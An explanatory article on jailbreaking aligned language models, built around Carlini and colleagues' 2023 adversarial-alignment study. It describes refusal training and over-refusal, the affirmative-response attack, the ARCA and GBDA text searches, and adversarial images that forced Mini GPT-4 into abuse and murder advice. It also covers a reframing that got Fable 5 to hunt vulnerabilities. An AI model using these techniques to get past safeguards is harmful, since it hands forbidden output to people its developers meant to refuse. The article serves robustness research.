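# Jailbreak attacks on aligned language models, and the adversarial evaluation begun by Carlini et al. (2023)

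## Refusal training and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained or built it to refuse. The developers of chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini want their models to answer nearly every request but refuse a few, such as those for bomb-making instructions or help finding a stranger's home address. Users soon found ways around these refusals. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes an early trick on ChatGPT, in which the user posed as a researcher who studied the harms of language models and needed samples of forbidden output.

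Stories of this kind show that refusals sometimes fail, but not how often or how much effort it takes. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, connected the stories to a problem that machine-learning researchers had studied for a decade, mainly in image recognition. They asked whether a model that behaves well with ordinary users still does so when an adversary chooses its input. Much of the later research on jailbreaks concerns that question. Understanding this research requires knowing how a model comes to refuse and what should count as getting past a refusal, which is less obvious than it seems.

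### How a text predictor learns to refuse

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. This objective does not separate good answers from bad ones. A pretrained model might continue a question with an answer or with five more questions, because web pages contain both. It also reproduces the abuse and profanity in its sources. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

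Their remedy, which they applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, had three steps. First, they hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Training on instructions paired with good responses is called instruction tuning. Second, the contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over a set of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to produce higher-scoring answers. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

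Contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the tuned models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. They also sometimes followed instructions in languages that were rare in the tuning data. Developers hope refusals will generalize in the same way, since nobody can write a demonstration for every harmful request.

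Refusal training applies these methods to harmful requests. Some of the demonstrations now show the model declining, and the graders, who may be people or other models, score a refusal above a harmful answer. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which operates through the same next-token computation that produces any other text. It has no separate code that checks requests against a list and blocks them. Training only makes an apology the likely opening after certain inputs, and an apology may not be likely after an input that differs enough from the training examples.

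Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same hazardous technical details, one worded as a neutral engineering problem and the other slightly more bluntly. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright. The team's explanation is that refusal training had tied refusal to the intent suggested by the wording rather than to the information requested. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusals that consist of a stock statement, a reason, or both. Those trained on reasons alone were more willing to answer harmless questions that look harmful. If the models had learned a rule about content, the phrasing of the example refusals should have made little difference.

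The chat itself is also less of a conversation than it seems. A chat model still continues one long text. The application lays the exchange out as a transcript, inserts special markers where the user's turns and the model's turns begin, and after the user's latest message adds the marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues from there. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the model receives

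P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post,

where ‖ means "joined to", X is what the user typed, and the other two parts are the earlier conversation and the markers. The user can put anything into X but cannot touch the rest, and so never controls the last few tokens before the answer starts. That is a real handicap, because an attacker who could write the opening words of the model's own turn would have a much easier job.

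Commercial products add further safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic listed access controls, offline monitoring and safety classifiers alongside the model's own training as safeguards for Claude Fable 5. A safety classifier is a separate model that inspects the conversation and blocks harmful requests or answers. The definition above includes "trained or built" because sometimes a component other than the chat model refuses the request.

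### The cost of refusing too much

Refusal training can also lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question that shares several words with an alarming one. When developers strengthen refusal training, models tend to refuse both harmless questions like this and dangerous ones more often.

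A safety score means little alone because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a defence that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Researchers therefore test both whether a model answers unsafe requests and whether it refuses safe ones. XSTest, a common test set used in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones written to resemble them. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts on national-security topics with a benign version, and reports that leading models differ considerably in how they balance the two kinds of error.

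Some developers deliberately accept over-refusal. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of benign and low-risk requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that they are more likely to catch dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

OpenAI took another route with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues replaced the choice between answering and refusing with what they call safe-completions. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

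r = h × s.

A clearly unsafe response gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores poorly on h, so the model does better by giving whatever general information the policy allows, or by explaining why it won't help and suggesting alternatives. The team trained two models that were meant to differ only in this respect. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the method as part of a wider move in the field away from bare refusals. Because a model trained this way will often answer in some form, a jailbreak now has to extract the detail that the model would otherwise withhold.

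### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary chooses to make a neural network behave wrongly. Take a classifier f that correctly labels a photograph x as a cat, y. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the pixels such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range.

A person would see the same cat in both pictures, but the classifier may now label the altered one a dog, or anything else the attacker chose. Finding such a δ is usually easy, because the attacker can compute how changing each pixel affects the classifier's error, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. Carlini and colleagues summarise a decade of results by saying that, for almost any trained network and any chosen behaviour, an attacker can construct an input that produces that behaviour.

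A jailbreak is an adversarial example that makes a chat model produce forbidden output, much as an adversarial example for a classifier makes it produce a wrong label. Not every adversarial example for a chat model is a jailbreak. For example, a sum worded so that the model gets it wrong fools the model without getting past any safeguard. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing jailbreaks as attacks that target the safety mechanisms to obtain output the developer designed the model to refuse.

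### The definition and its borders

*SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research, gives the definition a formal shape. Let M be a safety-trained model and P_harm a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to get a new prompt, P_j = T(P_harm), and the model returns a response R = M(P_j). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(R, P_harm) = true,

where the judge is whatever decides that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. The judge compares R with P_harm and never looks at P_j, since the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

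This definition is stricter than everyday usage in two ways. First, the plain request has to fail. If a model answers a harmful question that somebody simply asked, its refusal training has a gap, but nobody has bypassed it. Second, the response has to provide what was asked for. Kumari, in *Explained*, an introduction for newspaper readers from November 2026, calls a jailbreak an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, and also reports Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. The first of these includes failed attempts, and the second could cover several things that are better kept separate.

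Jailbreaks are most often confused with prompt injection, in which an honest user asks a model to process something, such as an email or a web page, that contains instructions hidden by a third party. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attacker violates. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Jailbreaks mostly aim at dangerous content, and injections at things like private data or unauthorised emails. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assigns the roles in a jailbreak the same way, treating the user as malicious and both the provider and the surrounding system as benign. Models' resistance to injection also varies widely, though the figures don't carry over to jailbreaks. iAfrica's *New Independent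 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time.

Someone who has a model's weights, or a developer's permission to train it further, can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses. The model may then give the same dangerous answer that a jailbreak would produce, but a jailbreak changes only the input, not the model.

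System-prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions that a developer or business has placed before the conversation. Anthropic does not try to prevent this with Claude, on the ground that it poses no cybersecurity risk, and publishes those instructions itself. A company that had trained its model to keep them secret could fairly call extraction a jailbreak under the definition used here, though it reveals configuration text rather than dangerous information such as a synthesis route.

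A model can also produce harmful output through ordinary error, just as the models of Ouyang and colleagues invented facts and missed false premises without any adversary. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, measures harmful responses separately with and without an attack. It grades a model's responses to potentially harmful prompts under normal conditions, applies a range of attack techniques, grades again with the same rubric, and reports the difference as the "Resilience Gap". None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested did as well under attack as in normal use.

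### Hard cases

If a user pastes in a harmful passage and the model repeats it on request, the output looks harmful, but Rando and colleagues regard this as a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new weakness. The formal definition mostly leads to the same conclusion, because a user who pastes in instructions evidently already has them. The exception is when the words themselves are the harm. If a developer trains a model never to print a certain slur, whoever supplies it, repeating it breaks the policy. Carlini and colleagues used toxic words of this sort as their target. Automated labels can blur the distinction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* used a labelling model called WildGuard, whose "harmful" label also covers responses that only restate the request.

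Suppose a user asks for a forbidden procedure in the form of a story, and the model writes a story that contains no procedure. According to Rando and colleagues, many automated judges treat anything other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, so they would count this response. It should not count, because it gives the user none of the forbidden procedure. A story with a working procedure would count, and so would a story whose content the policy forbids in any form, such as certain sexual material. Even people can find it difficult to tell a working procedure from one included only for effect, unless they are experts.

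People disagree most about dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A security engineer and a network intruder may ask the same question, and a correct answer helps both. If the developer meant the model to answer, a correct answer is not a jailbreak, even when the person asking has bad intentions. However, the developer's intention may be unclear.

A dispute in mid-2026 shows how blurry the boundary of what counts as a jailbreak can be. Amazon found that Fable 5 would look for security holes if the user presented a security-testing exercise as ordinary code repair, and the United States government responded with export restrictions. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* doubted that this should be called a jailbreak, since weaker models, including the open-source Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes. But how dangerous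 an output is and whether the model was supposed to withhold it are separate questions. Anthropic later published categories that class finding vulnerabilities other models can already find as "low-risk dual use". It says that it expects to allow many such requests, but also that it blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. Getting a blocked request through is a jailbreak by the definition, because it defeats a safeguard, but it is a minor one because Anthropic does not much mind people having the output.

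Policies also differ between companies. Scale AI noted in *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard it has since retired, that what counts as harm depends on a product's purpose and is likely to vary from company to company. The same response could therefore be a jailbreak of one company's model but acceptable under another's policy. A company can also change its own policy. OpenAI used to have its models refuse anything that too closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, and a broad overview of how car thieves operate is now acceptable. Because whether a response is a jailbreak depends on the model and the policy it is under, anyone who compares models has to apply one standard to all of them. Scale AI did this by keeping to harms that nearly every developer would want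 to prevent.

Whether an attack is a jailbreak is a separate question from whether it matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, released a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that, under this scheme, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools.

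### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker can change

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| White-box | The model's architecture, parameters and internal states, and the gradients of any value inside it |
| Black-box with scores | Answers to any query, plus the scores or probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens |
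| Black-box, outputs only | Answers to any query, as text |

A person typing into a chat website has the lowest level of access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the highest. The main advantage of the highest level is access to gradients, which an attacker can use to estimate how a change to the input would affect the probability of a chosen output. Someone who sees only the text has to discover this by trial and error. Scores are a partial substitute for gradients, since an attacker can use them to see whether a failed attempt came closer to working. Many jailbreaks need neither, because they rely on clever wording that works at the lowest level of access and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

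An attacker's power also depends on how far the input may change, and jailbreaks differ from image attacks in this respect. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes keeps the correct label the same. Without it, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". A chat model's forbidden output is forbidden whatever the input was. Rando and colleagues therefore conclude that no meaningful bound exists for jailbreaks, because nothing about the original input needs preserving. The user can rephrase the request, translate it, bury it in a long document or spread it over many messages. The user also has no need to hide these changes, since the person who writes the strange input is the one who wants the answer.

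A chat model is harder to defend than an image classifier. The goal for an image classifier can be stated as correct labels on every picture within a given distance of the originals, and two defences can be compared by how close they come to it. The corresponding goal for a chat model covers every text that anyone could type, with no agreed distance for measuring partial success. Researchers have not solved even the bounded image problem after more than ten years of work.

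## Adversarial alignment: the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues

Carlini and colleagues released *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They presented it in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and revised the paper in May 2024. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, Stanford, the University of Washington and ETH Zurich. Two of them, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already worked on how to distinguish sound tests of defences from weak ones.

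Carlini and colleagues call a model "aligned" if its developer has tuned it to be helpful and harmless, and "adversarially aligned" if it stays that way when an adversary writes the input. In 2023 there was decent evidence that tuning made models better behaved in general, but they point out that almost all the evidence on harmlessness came from test cases that people had written. Such tests estimate how often a model misbehaves on the kinds of input the testers thought of, whereas adversarial alignment depends on whether any input at all makes it misbehave. A model that fails on one input in a billion will pass nearly every ordinary test, but it will fail an adversarial test if somebody can find that input.

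### Why the worst case

Researchers study adversarial examples for two main reasons. Some want to know whether a system will withstand a real opponent, such as a spammer trying to get past a content filter. Others want to measure a system's worst-case behavior. An engineer, for example, may want to know how badly a self-driving car could behave, even under conditions that nobody would deliberately create. Each failure they find shows that the worst case is at least that bad.

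Carlini and colleagues mostly had the second reason. They wanted to find the limits of current alignment methods, so they accepted any valid input that produced the forbidden output, whoever might plausibly send it. Their inputs could be meaningless strings of tokens, unlike the role-playing stories people were then using on ChatGPT. They also gave themselves white-box access to every model. They still expected the attacks to be practical, both for a malicious user and for an honest one who copies in text from somebody malicious.

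Some alignment researchers think that sufficiently advanced models could threaten human survival unless they are aligned. Carlini and colleagues argue that if they are right, an attack that undid such a model's alignment would be devastating. Their case doesn't depend on this threat, since they think existing models already carry ordinary security risks.

Carlini and colleagues judged the short-term risks of publishing their attacks to be small because the attacks needed a model's weights, and anyone who had the weights of an open aligned model could usually also download the unaligned model it was built from. For the long term, they compared their work to cryptanalysis, since nobody can design a secure cipher without knowing how people break ciphers.

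### A check for toxic output

To run thousands of attacks, the team needed a kind of harm that a program could recognise. They chose toxic language. Write Gen(X) for the text that a model generates from an input X, and isToxic for a function that checks this text. The input causes harm if

isToxic(Gen(X)) = true.

Chat products usually add some randomness when they pick each token, so one input can lead to different answers. For that case the paper offers a looser condition,

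Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))] > ε,

where ε is some probability above zero. The experiments avoid the complication by setting the randomness to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token. This keeps things simple, but it probably misses some failures. If an input would produce a toxic answer one time in five under normal sampling, the most probable answer may still be clean, and the experiment then counts the attack as a failure. A real user could just ask again.

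The function isToxic searches the output for a harmful phrase, such as a curse, that the team chose before each trial. It counts the output as toxic if the phrase appears anywhere. The team calls this definition extremely simplistic and notes that what people find toxic depends on culture and context. Using a neural toxicity classifier instead would have had its own problems. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried using such classifiers as the goal of a search in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, and the search returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. A word search avoids this particular failure because it checks only whether the phrase is present.

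Making a model curse is a poor measure of harm because, as the team concedes, anyone can find curses on the internet. The experiments instead measure whether an attacker can make the model produce a phrase chosen in advance. Carlini and colleagues argue that the same attacks could trigger worse behaviour in larger and more capable systems. That seems plausible, since the method doesn't depend on the phrase being rude, but they tested it only with a few examples on small models.

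The trials also differ a little from a typical jailbreak. The attacker is given harmless conversations, so the model has no harmful request to refuse. The attack has to overcome the model's general tendency to stay polite.

### The tokens the attacker cannot reach

The team took conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between a person and an assistant, and cut each one off after a few rounds. The attacker could then add tokens to the user's latest message. The text before this addition (P_pre) and the marker after it (P_post) were off limits, as in any chat product, so the attacker needs an X for which

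isToxic(Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post)) = true.

Earlier work had given the attacker an easier task. Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, and in their set-up the attacker wrote either the entire prompt, giving Gen(X), or the last part of it, giving Gen(P_pre ‖ X). Either way, the model's output directly follows the attacker's text, so the attacker can stop partway through a familiar phrase and let the model finish it. For example, Jones and colleagues found short prompts that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed with the names of United States senators, and many of these prompts ended in a political title.

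P_post prevents this trick. The model starts a new turn, so the toxic phrase has to appear in a reply, where it is much less natural. Carlini and colleagues think the easier setting is still realistic for some products, such as code-completion tools, which, unlike chatbots, continue from exactly where the user stopped.

### Aiming at the first words of the answer

To search for X efficiently, an attacker needs a score that improves as the search gets closer. But isToxic returns only yes or no, and only for a finished answer. Many different answers would be toxic, so the attacker also has no single text to aim for.

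If the answer is 200 tokens long, the model has to run 200 times, once per token, before anyone can check the result. Each run, from the input to the predicted next token, is called a forward pass. To find out how changing X would change the verdict, the attacker would then have to trace the effect back through all 200 passes. This whole process evaluates only one candidate for X.

Carlini and colleagues replaced this goal with a surrogate objective. They fixed a short harmful opening, t₁ … tₖ, and searched for an X that made the model likely to begin its answer with it. The score is

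log P(t₁ … tₖ | P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post ‖ t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Because the attacker already knows the opening, they can append it to the prompt instead of having the model generate it. A single forward pass then gives the probability of every tᵢ, each computed as if the model had already produced the tokens before it. The computation required no longer depends on how long the full answer would be.

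If the test is a word search, success on the surrogate guarantees success on the real goal, because a phrase in the first few tokens of the answer is also in the whole answer. But the attacker may have set a harder task than necessary. A model might be easy to steer towards a toxic remark in its fourth sentence and still be very unlikely to open with one.

In a later talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini calls this method the "affirmative response attack" and illustrates it with a different target. The user asks for an insult, and the attack makes the model begin its answer with "OK". Since "OK" is not toxic, the guarantee no longer holds, and the attack works only if the model goes on to write the insult. It often does, because a language model picks each token to fit the text so far, and text that starts by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it.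 But the model can also back out after a bad start, as it did in a few of the 2023 trials.

### Two ways to search through text

Even with a good score, text is difficult to search. An attacker working on an image can brighten a pixel very slightly and see whether the score improves. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The attacker has to swap one token for another, and a gradient is an unreliable guide to the effect of a swap because it describes the effect of very small changes. The attacker also can't try every combination. LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to fill 30 positions.

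Researchers had known about this weakness of text attacks for some time. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) noted that attacks on image classifiers could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task, whereas arguably the best attack on BERT, a widely used text model, still left it about 11% accurate at sorting news articles. Their own method, GBDA, gets around the lack of in-between tokens by blending real ones. At each position, it keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model a blend of tokens in those proportions. The proportions can change smoothly, so gradients can guide the search. The method then draws real tokens from the probabilities and checks whether any of the resulting texts succeeds. Some fail because the search used blends rather than real tokens.

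GBDA was designed to make a classifier mislabel a text without changing the text's meaning much, and it did this well. It cut BERT's accuracy on the news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%. But a news classifier has only a few possible outputs, and the attack succeeds if it produces any wrong one. An attacker targeting a chat model wants one particular phrase, and the model selects from its whole vocabulary at every step.

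Jones and colleagues built ARCA, the other method that Carlini and colleagues tested, to help developers find bad behaviour before release. It works with real tokens throughout and changes one position at a time. It uses gradients to roughly rank possible replacements, then runs the model on the most promising ones to score them exactly. In the original experiments it clearly outperformed GBDA. For toxic comments three tokens long, ARCA found a working prompt for GPT-2 58% of the time and GBDA 4% of the time, counting only comments that at least one of the tested methods could produce. When all the three-token comments were counted, every method failed more often than it succeeded, even though the attacker wrote the entire prompt.

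### What happened on text

Carlini and colleagues ran both methods on three models. GPT-2 was not trained as a chatbot or aligned. They describe LLaMA as a model trained to chat, with no explicit attempt at alignment. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further fine-tuning, was the aligned model. The target phrases were one to three tokens long and came from the toxic comments that Jones and colleagues had collected. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question.

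| Model | Alignment | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% ± 4% | 84% ± 3% | 16% ± 3% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% ± 1% | 61% ± 6% | 10% ± 1% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% ± 2% | 8% ± 2% | 1% ± 1% |

GBDA did no better from the earlier position, where it reached 12% on GPT-2.

When the adversarial text was placed after the question, the ARCA attack succeeded in 84% of trials on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but only 8% on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues accepted that, on the face of it, the training behind models like Vicuna was an effective defence against the best text attacks then available.

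The column for ARCA before the question makes that harder to believe. The success rate fell from 67% on GPT-2 to 2% on LLaMA, and alignment can't explain the drop because neither model had any. Vicuna did slightly worse than LLaMA. The most likely explanation is the distance between the attacker's tokens and the answer. When those tokens come first, the whole question and the markers come between them and the answer, and ARCA's inventors had designed it for prompts that run straight into the output. The drop from 61% to 8% in the other column may be partly due to this too. Fine-tuning on conversations presumably teaches a model to treat the marker as the start of a new, polite reply, whether or not anybody has trained it to avoid harm.

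Carlini and colleagues were not surprised by the low rates. They pointed out that ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even when Jones and colleagues let it control every token up to the toxic phrase. The comparison is a bit awkward because Carlini and colleagues' own GPT-2 figures are well above 40%. The difference may come from prompt length, since Jones and colleagues allowed the attacker two to eight tokens and Carlini and colleagues allowed 30.

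The word search also made mistakes. The team read a sample of the outputs and found that most were toxic as expected, but in fewer than ten cases the label was doubtful. In one, Vicuna opened with a curse, then said that it was kidding and offered to help. In another, it followed an abusive first line with a note that such language was inappropriate. The search counted both as successes for the attacker, so a stricter test would have lowered Vicuna's 8% further. The search could also miss successful attacks, because it would have counted an abusive answer without the chosen phrase as a failure.

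The low figures for Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on problems they knew had solutions, and the attacks mostly failed on those too.

### How aligned was Vicuna?

Vicuna had less safety training than ChatGPT. According to its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the university-based group LMSYS made the model by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. LMSYS filtered out some inappropriate conversations but describes no training on harmful requests, no human graders and no reward model. If Vicuna refused requests, it had presumably learned to do so from ChatGPT's refusals in those conversations. LMSYS warned that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety or reduce toxicity,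 and it put a separate OpenAI filter in front of the public demonstration.

Carlini and colleagues say Vicuna was fine-tuned to prevent toxic output, which is more than its makers claimed. They may have meant a different model, since the Vicuna link in their appendix leads to an announcement of StableVicuna by the AI company Stability AI. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *StableVicuna* describes this model as the original Vicuna with further tuning by RLHF, which would fit the word "aligned" much better. But the results table labels the model as instruction-tuned, which suggests the original. The paper doesn't make clear which of the two was tested with the text attacks.

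LMSYS describes LLaMA as a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it to make the chatbot Vicuna. If Carlini and colleagues attacked the base model, then the 53-point difference between LLaMA and Vicuna in the table could reflect both chat training and alignment training, and can't be attributed to either alone.

The models tested were small, open research models from early 2023, without any of the safeguards that companies now put on their products. The percentages show only how well two old attacks worked on those models, so they can't be used to judge how hard it is to jailbreak a current system.

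### Attacking through images

By mid-2023, developers were building models that accept images as well as text. OpenAI had announced this ability for GPT-4 and Google had announced it for Gemini, but neither company had released it to the public when the team ran its experiments. The team instead used the open models LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter, and Mini GPT-4 (which is not an OpenAI product).

All three models attach a vision network to a language model. The vision network turns the picture into a list of numbers that summarise its content. In LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, a second, smaller network converts this summary into vectors like those the language model normally gets from words, and the language model processes them alongside the user's text. LLaMA Adapter instead adds the visual information inside the language model.

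Images are easier for an attacker to use than text because every step from the pixels to the first words of the answer is a smooth calculation, so gradients work as they do on image classifiers. A picture also has many thousands of values to adjust, compared with 30 tokens of text. The vectors that reach the language model needn't match any word in its vocabulary, so the attacker can send it inputs that no typed message could produce.

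Carlini and colleagues adapted a standard method for fooling image classifiers to make the models produce the same harmful openings as in the text experiment. They started from images of random noise and ran the search for at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded on every model with every prompt.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |
| Mini GPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
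| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |

The last column measures how far the finished image had moved from the noise that the search started with. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, the distortion is

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The team set no meaningful limit on the distortion, so the success rate isn't comparable with results on image classifiers under a strict limit. They said there was no inherent reason to keep the distortion low, and reported it only to show how little effort the attack needed. It might matter if an outsider wanted an honest person to upload the picture without suspecting anything, though the images measured here started as noise, which would look odd even before the attack changed them.

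The paper's averages show a smaller difference in vulnerability between the models than the tenfold one it mentions twice, once in describing LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others and once in its conclusion. LLaMA Adapter needed about 4.5 times as much distortion as LLaVA (3.91 / 0.86), and the two versions of Mini GPT-4 needed about three times as much. These smaller differences still support the team's broader point that details of how developers build these models affect how easy they are to attack. Even LLaMA Adapter was hardly safe, since the attack worked every time.

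The two rows for Mini GPT-4 allow a rough comparison between alignment methods. The attack needed an average distortion of 2.71 against the version with RLHF and 2.51 against the instruction-tuned version, but the distortion for each version varied by far more than the difference between these averages. The experiment was too coarse to show whether the extra training gave any protection against this attack.

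The team also tried a few requests that were harmful in themselves, which is closer to an ordinary jailbreak. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 wrote a stiff but civil complaint about noise if given a plain noise image, and a page of abuse if given an adversarial one. When asked how to kill a neighbour and get away with it, the model first declined and suggested mediation and a crisis line, but with an adversarial image it gave rambling advice about maps, the weather and having a backup plan. Carlini and colleagues thought this advice was rather poor because the model lacked ability, and said a better model might give more useful and therefore more harmful answers. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often a full harmful answer follows a forced opening, but they show that the attack can produce more than a single rude phrase.

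Mini GPT-4 is the most interesting of the three for judging the text results, because its makers left its language model, Vicuna, unchanged when they attached the vision component. In the text experiment, ARCA got a toxic phrase out of Vicuna in at most 8% of trials. Here, an attacker who could send it arbitrary vectors succeeded in every trial, so training had not removed Vicuna's ability to produce the forbidden output. This doesn't prove that a typed message could do the same, since the vectors from an image may correspond to no possible text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better method of searching through text would also be able to make aligned models produce harmful output.

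## Why a failed attack does not show that a model is robust

The ARCA attack made Vicuna produce a toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. Either most of the failed trials had no working text of the permitted length, or working texts existed and ARCA missed them. The success rate doesn't show which, because the search fails in both cases.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the low rates were no evidence of robustness. Their argument has three premises:

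1. If attacks on a model usually fail, either the model is robust or the attacks are weak.
2. An attack that can tell robust models from vulnerable ones must at least succeed in cases where somebody has already found a solution.
3. The best text attacks of early 2023 usually failed in such cases.
4. So their failure on an aligned model does not show that the model is robust.

The conclusion is only that nobody had tested aligned models properly, not that they are vulnerable. The third premise needed an experiment, which the team ran. The first is hard to deny. In image classification, when competent people attacked a model and failed, the model usually wasn't robust, though a reader might still think robustness is the likelier explanation for such a failure.

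### Image defences that only seemed to work

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put a number on how easily ordinary tests miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, the probability that a million random tests catch a failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

A deliberate search for failures can do far better, but only if it works. The same guide warns against relying on standard attacks with their default settings. The designers of these attacks tuned them against earlier defences, so they may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

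Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One method retrained the classifier to put such images in a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier and succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion. All ten methods failed against attacks designed for them, though a few made the attacks slightly harder.

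Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained one common reason for such mistakes. A gradient-based attack changes the image in the direction the gradient indicates. If a defence adds a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, the attack can fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist. The team examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the other partly. One of the two remaining defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, held up much better, with 47% of images still labelled correctly under attack.

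By 2020, people who proposed defences knew they were supposed to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the team had to study each one and design an attack for it.

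According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on adversarial examples remains effective in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

This is a good reason to suspect a weak attack first when a neural network appears robust, but it does not prove that Vicuna was vulnerable.

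### Testing the attack

Until 2022, researchers usually showed that an evaluation was too weak by breaking the defence with a better attack, which could take a lot of work. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to check the attack directly.

One way to test an attack is to keep most of the defended classifier but replace its last layer, and train the new layer to separate images very close to a chosen picture from images at the edge of the permitted distance. If the new layer does this perfectly, every sampled image at the edge is an adversarial example for the altered classifier. If the original attack then finds none when run on this classifier, the attack is at fault.

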